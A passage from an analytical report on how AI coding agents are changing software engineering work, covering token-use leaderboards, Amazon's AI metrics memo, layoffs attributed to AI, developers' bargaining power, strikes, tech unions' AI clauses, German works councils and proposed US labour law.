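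Surveys do not show which reaction is more common. Business Insider began a series on the subject with *Inside AI’s Transformation of Software Engineering Jobs* (2026). Some respondents said AI had made their jobs "worse in many ways", while others were solving harder problems and felt they remained in control, according to the summary in The News International's *AI is reshaping software engineering, here's what developers say* (2026). In an unscientific survey of 167 engineers for Business Insider's *We asked over 150 software engineers about vibe-coding. Here's what they said*, 75 felt they were keeping up, 30 felt ahead, 27 felt behind and 28 did not use AI coding tools.

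In the Korean survey, workers who saved time tended to be more satisfied even if they produced no more. However, fairly few reported a clear improvement in both their time and the kind of tasks they did.

### Seniority and outsourcing centres

Srinivasa Desikan argues that the gains go mainly to senior engineers in rich countries, because an engineer's position determines whether they keep the hours AI saves. The programmer Steve Yegge calls this the "AI vampire" problem. Willison chooses his own hours and projects, so he can stop when he is tired, but a junior employee who finishes early will probably get another task. Desikan also worries about engineers in cities such as Bangalore, whose place in the world economy depends on foreign demand for cheap code.

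In outsourcing, the contract helps decide who benefits. Suppose a firm in Bangalore charges a foreign client $30 an hour for a 100-hour job, and agents cut the job to 70 hours:

| Contract | Client pays before | Client pays with agents | Who gains first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the hour | $3,000 | $2,100 | The client, by $900 |
| Fixed price | $3,000 | $3,000 | The outsourcing firm, by 30 hours of its engineers' time |

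The engineers gain free time only if their employer does not fill the 30 hours with other work. Under the hourly contract, the firm has also lost $900 in revenue and may decide it needs fewer engineers. An American employee can also lose saved hours to her employer, but the engineer in Bangalore has both an employer and a client who want those hours.

There is little evidence on working conditions in outsourcing centres, so it is hard to tell whether this is happening. Desikan relies on engineers' own writing, conversations with friends and former colleagues, and more than four million posts and comments on Hacker News and Reddit. These sources show what engineers worry about but do not measure their hours. Desikan acknowledges that Hacker News leans toward founders and senior engineers, so the forums may well miss many of the people with the most to lose. Raymond and Dillon's estimate for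 technical hiring in India was too imprecise to show even whether there were fewer jobs.

The evidence on seniority is mixed. Suh and Oh found that less experienced workers saved more time, with a 20-year gap in experience corresponding to a difference of about 1.9 percentage points of working time. This goes against Desikan's argument, although the finding covers all occupations, not just software engineering. The payroll and hiring data support Desikan's argument, since they show that young people have had more trouble getting jobs exposed to AI.

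### Tokenmaxxing

AI companies measure the use of their models in tokens, each about three-quarters of a word. In early 2026, many technology firms treated high token use as a sign of a good employee, and trying to use as many tokens as possible was called "tokenmaxxing". ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year was not using $250,000 worth of tokens.

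Managers at Meta told employees in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation for the following year. In January 2026, the company changed its performance reviews to offer its best performers bonuses of more than 200 percent. According to Fortune (2026), an employee built a token dashboard named Claudeonomics, and some staff left AI agents working for hours to raise their token counts. The employee took the dashboard down in April after its data leaked outside the company. Meta kept a separate official dashboard for software engineers.

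Microsoft had a leaderboard too. Some of its most senior engineers, who had generally written little code before, were in the top five, and vice-presidents who spent most of the day in meetings were in the top 20. An engineer there told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that they were burning tokens to avoid being seen as using too few, and had no interest in reaching the top. A leaderboard can therefore change how people work even without a prize.

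Amazon had a ranking, Kirorank, that scored staff on their use of its AI coding platform, Kiro. Some employees climbed it by giving agents pointless tasks. Amazon closed the ranking in May and said it had never been a formal or approved tool. But the Financial Times found that staff were also inflating their token counts to meet internal usage targets, according to IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?*. They did so even though Amazon's leaders had told them that token tracking would not affect performance evaluations.

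Researchers at DORA warn that leaderboards can cause stress and make people afraid for their jobs. They have also heard of developers hiding their best prompts from colleagues to stay ahead. A company that uses leaderboards may end up with more AI use but less knowledge of how to use AI well.

Most firms changed course because of the bills. A consultant at Bain gave the example of $200 per developer a month, which comes to $4 million a month for a company with 20,000 developers. Token costs at the firms she advised had been doubling almost every other month. According to Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, the heaviest spenders paid $7,500 per employee a month. The two figures put very different pressure on a developer earning the 2025 median salary:

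| AI cost per developer | A year | Share of median salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 a month | $2,400 | 2% |
| $7,500 a month | $90,000 | 66% |

At $200, a small improvement in productivity covers the cost of the tokens. At $7,500, the developer would have to become far more productive, and Chen and Stratton ruled out a rise of more than 12 percent in finished tasks at the average firm that adopted agents. The heaviest spenders may gain more than that, but they need to gain much more to cover the cost.

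By June, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were capping employees' AI use. Large companies also began sending easy requests to cheaper models. Developers who had been under pressure in April to use more tokens could face limits on their use in the summer.

### What Amazon still measures

In October 2026, Amazon published a memo to its software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). Terkowitz admits that token use, adoption of AI tools and counts of code changes are "deeply flawed" measures. Amazon had used them because long-term results arrive late and are hard to trace to a cause. Terkowitz says that engineers who find that AI does not help with their work should document why and tell their managers.

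However, Terkowitz also writes that the measures have correlated well with the results that matter, and that people who do not adopt AI or increase their output are falling behind. He thinks the measures are appropriate, if used with care, for engineers thinking about their careers. The correlation could be real and still not justify this use. A team with an urgent product to build may both use more AI and deliver more, and a token count stops being informative once people run agents to raise it.

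*Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the company has also set a target for more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI each week. A newer measure, "normalised deployments", tracks which engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. It is harder to inflate with pointless tasks, though managers still have to decide what counts as useful.

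Under the memo, managers should look especially at the 10th percentile of AI use, to find out why adoption is low there, and at the 90th, to check that heavy use produces more. This is sensible, but a percentile creates a different incentive from a fixed target. A developer meets the weekly target by using AI every week. Because there is a bottom tenth even if everyone uses AI all day, a nervous engineer always has a reason to use it a little more than her colleagues. The memo does not state whether the numbers count in formal reviews or promotions.

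### Control, or recovering the cost

Some of Amazon's practices fit Braverman's view that managers use technology to take control of the work. Yu's managers warned him in 2025 not to trust AI-generated code too much, but within half a year, company rules required using AI. Under such a rule, the company decides how engineers do the job as well as what they deliver. Amazon engineers had already told the New York Times in 2025 that AI was officially optional but necessary to meet output goals that affected their performance reviews. Some compared their work to jobs in the company's warehouses, which robots had made more repetitive, according to TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*.

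Token dashboards give managers a new record of how each engineer works, but not a way to tell good code from bad, which Kraft thought managers lacked. An engineer who spends an afternoon finding the flaw in the parcel feature may use fewer tokens than one who has an agent rewrite the page six times.

The caps on AI use are better explained by cost than by a wish for control, which would not explain why the firms began rationing AI soon after the bills arrived. But pressure to recover the cost cannot explain why they first encouraged unlimited use, which made the bills so large. They were probably betting on higher output and afraid of falling behind competitors. Smaller project teams are consistent with an ordinary attempt to save on labour.

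Some of the pressure did not come from managers. An employee built Meta's dashboard, Stannard's pressure was self-imposed, and staff at the company in the Berkeley study worked longer without being ordered to use AI. Amazon invites engineers to explain where AI does not help, which leaves them some discretion, much as Friedman's "responsible autonomy" would predict.

Firms that stopped rewarding high token use still measure individuals. Amazon kept its adoption figures after closing Kirorank. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, plans to reserve heavy AI use for its most efficient engineers, according to The Information's *Cognition's Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers*. The motive may well be cost, but the plan also gives managers more power over individual developers. Unlike a developer who writes code by hand, one who works through agents needs a token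 allowance. If her manager reduces it, she will have less finished work to show at her next review.

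## Bargaining power, from outside offers to union contracts

A developer whose manager cuts her token allowance can look for a better job, or she and her colleagues can demand a rule about allowances. Most US developers have only the first option, because few have a union. In both cases, her bargaining power depends a lot on whether her employer believes that an AI agent could do her work, and employers are sometimes wrong about that.

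### Outside offers and quits

Outside offers seem to have held up better for senior developers than for junior ones, since senior roles have helped lead the recovery in US software job listings. Junior hiring has fallen, so young developers' threats to leave are less convincing.

Quit rates would be a useful check, since people mostly quit when they have another job to go to. But the US government's monthly survey of quits groups workers by industry, not occupation, so it has no figure for developers. The closest evidence is that young workers in ADP's payroll records left jobs exposed to AI less often after 2022. They may have stayed because other firms weren't hiring, but the figure combines quits with dismissals, so firms may instead have dismissed fewer people.

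Counter-offers are even harder to study because firms seldom publish them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe one from Block, the payments company whose founder attributed its mass layoffs to AI. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist there, wrote that the company had pushed AI on everyone with "very limited gains in productivity". She turned down a 75 percent raise meant to keep her and quit.

Block would not have offered an employee 75 percent more pay to stay if it believed AI could do her job nearly as well. The offer also suggests she had been earning much less than she was worth to the company. But this is one person's account, and the people Block laid off had no such leverage.

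### Layoffs blamed on AI

Narayanan and Kapoor call most AI layoff stories in software "AI washing", meaning companies use AI as a respectable excuse for cuts they would have made anyway. Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April 2026, and its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, mainly cited AI. But the company had never made a full-year profit since going public in 2017, and an activist investor was demanding savings. About 150 of the cuts were spread across many kinds of job in its augmented reality division, whereas one would expect AI to affect programmers throughout the company. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press blamed AI, but Intuit's chief executive said "none of it had to do with AI".

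Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 59 percent of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it was better received than citing financial trouble. An analyst at Forrester, a research firm, found that nine out of ten companies preparing such layoffs had no tested AI system ready to do the work.

This is good evidence that companies exaggerate, though it doesn't show that AI played no part. A firm that is short of money may cut more deeply because it expects agents to make up the difference. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and another 39 percent had made smaller ones. Only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they were already using.

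Narayanan and Kapoor take the tenfold gap as a sign that executives have fallen for misleading stories. That may be right, but when an executive cuts jobs because he expects too much of AI, AI is the real reason for the cuts and not an excuse, even if it never does the work.

### Why an exaggerated threat can still hold down pay

Suppose a developer is thinking of asking for a $10,000 raise and believes she has a 40 percent chance of getting it. She also worries that asking might put her on the next layoff list, and losing her job would cost her about $60,000 in missed pay. Looking only at the first year, it is worth asking if

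q × R > p × L,

where q is her chance of getting the raise, R is the raise, p is the added risk of a layoff and L is what a layoff would cost her.

| Layoff risk she expects from asking | Expected gain | Expected loss | Worth asking? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $4,000 | $1,200 | Yes |
| 10% | $4,000 | $6,000 | No |

These numbers are invented, but her estimate of the risk only has to rise from 2 to 7 percent before she keeps quiet. A few headlines about companies replacing engineers could raise it that much, even if her own employer could not manage without her.

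Developers see every day what agents get wrong, so they should be harder to frighten than most people, but managers may be easier to mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, as arguing that chief executives can quickly build a prototype with AI but don't see the 90 percent of the work that turns it into a product. A manager who overlooks that work may carry out a threat that makes no business sense, so a developer has reason to be careful even when she knows the manager is wrong. However, a manager who underrates a developer may lose her if she has another offer.

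### Could developers still win a strike?

Workers' collective leverage depends on how much a work stoppage costs their employer, how easily the employer can replace them, and what the law allows each side to do. AI agents affect all three, but developers' strikes may still work.

Even before AI code generation, strikes by software engineers took time to hurt employers. When an online shop's developers walk out, its software keeps taking orders, and the damage builds only as faults go unrepaired and new features are delayed. Strikes therefore work best when the employer can't wait. For example, the Times Tech Guild, a union of about 700 engineers, designers, product managers and analysts at the New York Times, went on strike in the week of the 2024 presidential election.

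Agents could help managers get through such a week. Suppose the shop has 20 developers and three managers who can program, and each of them can work 150 hours a month. During a strike, the urgent work amounts to six features a month. With the hours per feature from the earlier examples, the managers could do this much by themselves:

| | Hours per feature | Features the managers finish | Share of urgent work |
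| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before agents | 100 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Agents write the code | 90 | 5 | 83% |
| AI also speeds up review and testing | 60 | 7.5 | All of it |

In every row, the managers produce only 15 percent of what the 20 developers would normally produce, because agents speed up the developers too. In a long strike, the shop therefore loses as large a share of its new features as it did before agents. But agents do weaken a short strike at a critical moment, because the managers can now handle the emergencies.

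Long strikes are expensive for developers. A developer earning the median US salary would lose about $3,100 in pay over an eight-day strike that included six working days. A 1 percent raise would make up that loss in a little over two years. A month's strike would cost about $11,300, which the same raise would take more than eight years to make up.

The example assumes that the managers know the program well enough to judge an agent's repairs. If they don't, they may approve a repair that fixes the checkout page but lets customers see one another's addresses. When only a few senior developers can safely approve changes, they could hold up almost everything. But the firm could also offer them a bonus, which would cost much less than giving everyone a raise.

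US law lets an employer permanently replace workers who strike over pay, but not those who strike over the employer's own violations of labour law. The Tech Guild walked out over such violations, according to NewsGuild of New York's *NY NEWSGUILD, NY TIMES REACH TENTATIVE DEAL ON HISTORIC FIRST TECH CONTRACT* (2024). Strikers in that position can't be permanently replaced by other people, but the firm can still use AI agents while they are out. Developers should not lose their right to organise by running a team of agents, because the law excludes supervisors from that right but defines them by their authority over other employees.

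The Times strike is the best available test, but a weak one. The timeline in the Times Tech Guild's *Let's build the future of journalism together* lists no bargaining sessions during the strike. The two sides reached a deal a month later, and 93 percent of voting members approved it. The strike may have led to the deal, or the two sides may already have been close to one after more than two years of talks. The strike also took place before capable coding agents were common.

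Workers in other jobs exposed to AI still think threatening to strike is worthwhile. Journalists at Reuters voted overwhelmingly in November 2026 to authorise a strike after more than a year of bargaining (NewsGuild, *Unionized journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorize strike*, 2026). The vote shows that they were confident, but not that a strike would succeed. As long as someone who knows the program has to approve the code that agents write, though, the claim that AI has made developers' strikes useless is too strong. It will become more plausible if agents can safely handle emergencies without such a person.

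### How many developers have a union

Unions represented 4.4 percent of US workers in computer occupations in 2025, compared with 11.2 percent of all workers, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. The figure was about 36 percent in education and library work and 1.1 percent in finance. If the rate for developers were the same as for all computer workers, unions would represent about 75,000 of the 1.7 million developers.

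Good pay explains part of this. Tim Newman of TechEquity, an advocacy group, told Axios that high wages and perks had given technology workers an "illusion of protection". Sean Fern, a software engineer and union member, sees a "large groundswell" of organising now that good engineers have found they can lose their jobs overnight. The coverage figures don't yet show a large increase, and Fern has an interest in encouraging one.

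Technology workers also organise over issues other than AI. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* describes Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google who joined the Tech Workers Coalition because he objected to how Israel was using the company's technology in Gaza. People like Carroll may want a say over what they build even when their pay is secure.

### ZeniMax testers and Microsoft

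ZeniMax, which Microsoft owns, makes video games such as Fallout and The Elder Scrolls. About 300 of its quality assurance (QA) staff formed a union in January 2023 as part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA). In December 2023, the union and ZeniMax reached a tentative agreement on AI, which Speed Matters' *ZeniMax Workers United-CWA collective bargaining* describes as the first at a major US technology company. The agreement is now Article 15 of the full contract, CWA's *Agreement Between ZeniMax Media Inc. (Quality Assurance) and Communications Workers of America* (2025), which runs from June 2025 to April 2028.

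When AI or "any other automation tools" may affect the testers' work, ZeniMax must notify the union and, if the union asks, "bargain the impacts". The decision to use the tool falls under Article 2, which leaves the methods of work and the power to abolish positions to management. Under that article, ZeniMax has no duty to bargain over such decisions unless another article requires it.

If ZeniMax buys an agent that plays through a game looking for bugs, the union can negotiate over retraining, workloads and who moves to other jobs. ZeniMax has to negotiate seriously but can reject the union's proposals, and the union can't veto the purchase.

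Article 15 of the contract calls for AI that "augments human ingenuity and capabilities" and sets a goal that tools should benefit workers rather than harm them. This is softer than Axios's report that the contract requires AI to support workers and not replace them. The union could cite Article 15 in a complaint, but an arbitrator, who cannot add to the contract, would have to decide how far a goal is binding.

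According to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*, US law already requires employers to bargain over using AI to do union members' work. If that is right, the ZeniMax testers' union may even have weakened its position, and a union with no AI clause might have a better claim to bargain over the decision to use AI.

Other articles would matter more to a tester who lost her job, because they require ZeniMax to give 60 days' notice with pay, then a week's pay for every six months of service, with a minimum of four weeks and a maximum of 39. A tester with four years' service would get about 17 weeks' pay in all. Temporary testers, except for one older group, get no such severance. Their contracts last at most a year, so ZeniMax could shrink its testing staff cheaply by not renewing them.

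Article 29 forbids ZeniMax from contracting out work if doing so directly leads to layoffs. But it refers to contracting with "internal or external workers", and an AI agent is probably neither, so the testers have firmer protection against outsourcing than against automation. Article 1 also prevents ZeniMax from filling a new kind of QA job, such as one for supervising testing agents, until the union has agreed to the wage.

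Testers can take a complaint through three levels of management to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. In exchange, they may not strike before the contract ends, even over violations of labour law. If the length of task that AI agents can do kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it would double about nine times during the contract. A clause that covers any automation tool will stay relevant longer than a list of banned tools, but the union can't strike to enforce it until 2028.

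There seems to be no public ruling on Article 15 yet. CWA's *It's in Your Contract* cites a Politico case as its example of an AI clause with "teeth". An arbitrator ruled against managers who had introduced AI tools without following the contract, and Axios reports that the managers dismantled the tools. Arbitration can therefore work, though a publisher's promises to its journalists may be more specific than ZeniMax's to its testers.

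### Technology workers at the University of California

In May 2026, 2,100 information technology staff at the University of California voted to join UPTE-CWA, which already represented some of their colleagues. Jacobin's *Unions Can Save Tech Workers and Tech Work* (2026) calls this the largest effort to organise technology workers in US history. The two organisers interviewed in the article do desktop support, server administration and teaching technology, so the group includes more than software developers.

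Members cited the layoff protections in the union's existing contract as one reason for joining. The interview presents the union's side, and it is better evidence of why people joined than of what the university would owe employees if it automated their jobs. Winning the vote also doesn't settle the new members' terms.

Under the older arrangement, a promotion could take a worker out of the union. Max Belasco, one of the organisers, had come to do specialised work at UCLA and accepted a promotion into a new job title outside the union. Within about a year, colleagues who had stayed in the union had caught up on pay, and Belasco was paying more for health insurance.

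A union whose contract protects particular job titles can lose members this way whenever their work changes, and AI is changing developers' work quickly. An employer might move the people who direct AI agents into a new non-union title and leave the union with the jobs that are disappearing. The university staff responded by bringing the other titles into the union. ZeniMax's testers dealt with a similar problem by getting a say in the pay for new QA jobs.

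### The New York Times Tech Guild

The Times refused to recognise the Tech Guild voluntarily in 2021, so the Guild's members held a vote the next year and won 404 to 88, as Fortune (2023) reports. They walked out for half a day in 2023 over orders to return to the office and for eight days in 2024. The three-year contract they ratified that December includes minimum salaries, annual raises, on-call pay and protection from dismissal without just cause.

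The AI clause that NewsGuild quotes creates a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence", which must meet twice a year if the Guild asks. The Times has to attend and listen, but the clause doesn't limit which tools it uses or how many engineers it employs.

The Guild's first big dispute over AI has been about monitoring. In May 2026, it filed two grievances accusing the Times of using AI to track its members' performance and of failing to notify the union, according to NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026). Slashdot's *The AI Fight Brewing Inside the New York Times* reports that the dispute involves two internal Times tools. Benjamin Harnett, a Times engineer who chairs the Guild's AI committee, compared the tracking to an arbitrary story quota for journalists.

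The union also filed a charge with federal labour regulators because the Times had not answered three requests for information about its use of AI. A Times spokesperson told Fox News that the company disagreed with how the grievance described the matter and would answer the request in due course, as it had with more than 80 others (*New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms*).

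These filings make unproven accusations, but they give the Times engineers a formal way to challenge the monitoring. Amazon's engineers have no such process for objecting to AI-use targets. The just-cause rule could also help the Times engineers, because the company would have to defend a dismissal based on a misleading AI score.

The Times's journalists belong to a separate union unit that negotiates its own contract. Katz (2026) reports in *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala* that they were still in dispute over AI and health care in September 2026, when they planned a protest at the paper's anniversary gala. Their unit chair, Jim Luttrell, told Fox News that managers agreed with the union on what the AI protections should be but would not put them in a contract. The company said the union had not answered its pay offer in 225 days.

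### Stronger clauses, and what they miss

Unions outside software have won firmer promises. The president of the NewsGuild told Axios that the union had 85 to 90 contracts with AI provisions. CJR, a journalism magazine, reports that ABC News agreed not to lay off current staff because of generative AI. The New Republic's contract also covers pay and vacancies. In technology, Fortune's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024) reports that about 25 people who write and design help pages for Google won limits on monitoring from their employer, the contractor Accenture.

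| Employer and staff | What the employer agreed to | What it can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ZeniMax, testers | Give notice of AI tools and bargain over their effects | Adopt the tools and abolish jobs |
| New York Times, technology staff | Discuss AI in a committee | Choose the tools |
| Accenture, Google Help staff | Not monitor keystrokes, and consider staff's views on software | Reject those views |
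| ABC News, journalists | Not lay off current staff because of generative AI | Leave posts empty when people quit |
| New Republic, editorial staff | Not use AI to cut jobs, fill vacancies or lower pay | Use AI as a secondary tool |

A ban on layoffs "due to" AI is harder to enforce than it looks, because the union has to show that AI caused them. Without such a clause, employers have some reason to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, but the clause gives them a strong reason to call the same cuts a restructuring.

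The ABC promise also covers only people who already have jobs, whereas AI has so far reduced employment mainly by reducing hiring. A clause on vacancies, like the New Republic's, addresses the drop in hiring more directly. A software firm would probably resist such a clause strongly, because the firm would have to hire a person for any vacancy that an AI agent could fill.

Accenture's staff organised late, and the company had laid off most of the original group before they got a contract. The new contract gives workers six weeks' paid time to look for other work when Accenture cuts jobs. Alphabet, Google's parent company, refused to negotiate with the workers, even though federal regulators had ruled that it was also their employer. Developers who work for contractors could face the same refusal from a client that decides how they use AI.

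### Will developers follow the testers?

QA staff were among the first in the US games industry to organise. Testers at Raven Software voted for a union in May 2022, after job cuts the previous December (Fortune, 2022). A ZeniMax tester told Fortune (2023) that companies across the industry paid QA departments very little and treated them as "replaceable cogs". If AI agents leave developers mostly checking code, and employers come to see them as replaceable too, developers might organise for the same reasons.

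But the ZeniMax testers had an unusual advantage, because Microsoft didn't oppose their union. It had promised not to oppose unions at Activision Blizzard, Raven's owner, while it was trying to buy the company, and it took the same approach at ZeniMax. This reassured staff that nobody would punish them for joining and let a third party confirm the union's majority without the longer official process, as O'Brien (2023) reports. More than 2,000 of Microsoft's game workers have since joined CWA under its neutrality agreement, according to NABET-CWA's *ZeniMax Workers United-CWA Members Reach Historic Tentative Agreement on First Contract*.

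Employer neutrality seems to help more with forming a union than with getting a contract. The ZeniMax testers' first contract took effect about 29 months after Microsoft recognised their union. The Times Tech Guild, whose employer was much less welcoming, waited about 33 months after its vote for a first contract.

The Times engineers also show that developers can organise without first becoming like testers. They began talking about a union in 2018 and voted for one in early 2022, when firms were competing hard for developers and coding agents barely existed. They worked alongside journalists who had long been unionised, which probably mattered more than any loss of skill.

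Developers are therefore more likely to follow the testers into a union where employers stay neutral or colleagues already have one than where the work is merely similar. Timing is also a problem. While a developer is hard to replace, she can usually get a raise by finding another offer, so she has little need for a union. Once agents make her easy to replace, she needs one more, but a strike would worry her employer less.

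### Works councils in Germany

German law gives employees some rights over new technology, so they don't have to win them in a contract. Staff in any workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council, which is separate from a union and may not call strikes. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's consent to introduce a technical system for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

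German courts apply this rule to systems that can monitor employees, even if the employer doesn't intend to use them that way. A dashboard showing how many tokens each engineer uses would almost certainly need the works council's consent. A works council at the New York Times could have held up the disputed tools until it agreed to them or the board ruled. The Tech Guild had to file grievances after the company started using them.

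The rule doesn't cover every use of AI. In 2024, a Hamburg labour court found that an employer didn't need the council's consent to let staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer couldn't see those accounts. A company-wide licence for a coding agent usually gives managers usage data, so the council would have a better case for requiring its consent.

Works councils have much less power over job losses. The employer must tell them about plans to use AI and consult them, and they can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. If a firm with more than 20 employees makes large cuts, the council can usually get a binding plan for severance pay, but it can't forbid the cuts. A German developer is therefore not much better protected against job losses than a ZeniMax tester, though she doesn't have to bargain for her rights.

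Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues that stronger rights for workers encourage firms to use AI to complement skills instead of replacing them, and includes a case study of Deutsche Telekom. This is plausible, because a firm that can't easily impose changes on its workers has more reason to retrain them. But Deutsche Telekom is a former state company with a strong union, so its experience may not apply to a software startup.

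### Proposals to change US law

The main proposal in the United States is the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. In November 2026, the Economic Policy Institute and a research institute of the AFL-CIO union federation published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, which recommends the act as part of AI policy. The Economic Policy Institute notes elsewhere that employers who illegally obstruct a union pay no fines under current law. A firm may therefore find it cheaper to break the law than to bargain.

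The versions of the PRO Act introduced in Congress so far would fine such employers and stop them from permanently replacing strikers. To speed up first contracts, they would also let a new union or the employer ask for a mediator after 90 days of bargaining without an agreement. If 30 days of mediation failed, an arbitration panel would set the terms. The Times Tech Guild ratified its first contract 29 months after its first bargaining session.

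Other proposals deal with AI directly. The No Robot Bosses Act would restrict employers' use of automated systems to make decisions about staff. The Stop Spying Bosses Act would require employers to disclose workplace surveillance and would ban some kinds of it. Both could help developers who have no union. The Center for American Progress also wants states to require public employers to bargain over AI, which would affect groups like the University of California's technology staff.

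Business groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce have long opposed the PRO Act, objecting that it would let outsiders impose contracts on companies, make workers pay fees to unions they don't want, and reclassify many freelancers as employees. The objection about outsiders has some merit in software, because an arbitration panel might set rules for coding tools it doesn't understand, and those rules could be out of date within a year. But a panel could avoid this by copying ZeniMax's clause, which names no particular tool.

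Employers also want to keep control over how they use AI. When a union at Harvard proposed a contract article on AI, the university rejected it and offered discussion forums instead. Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that the university may use AI "in its sole discretion". NewsGuild reports that employers are reluctant to accept enforceable limits on a technology that keeps changing.

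It is reasonable to object to negotiating over every new model, because AI companies release them every few months and a software firm that had to wait for an agreement each time would fall behind. The objection is much weaker against severance pay or a ban on secret monitoring, because neither depends on which model the firm uses.

Even much stronger union laws would do little for junior developers who can't get hired, because unions bargain mainly for people who already have jobs. A contract could require firms to fill vacancies with people or to take on a set number of trainees. But senior developers would have to use some of their leverage to win such a clause, and they may eventually earn more if juniors remain scarce.
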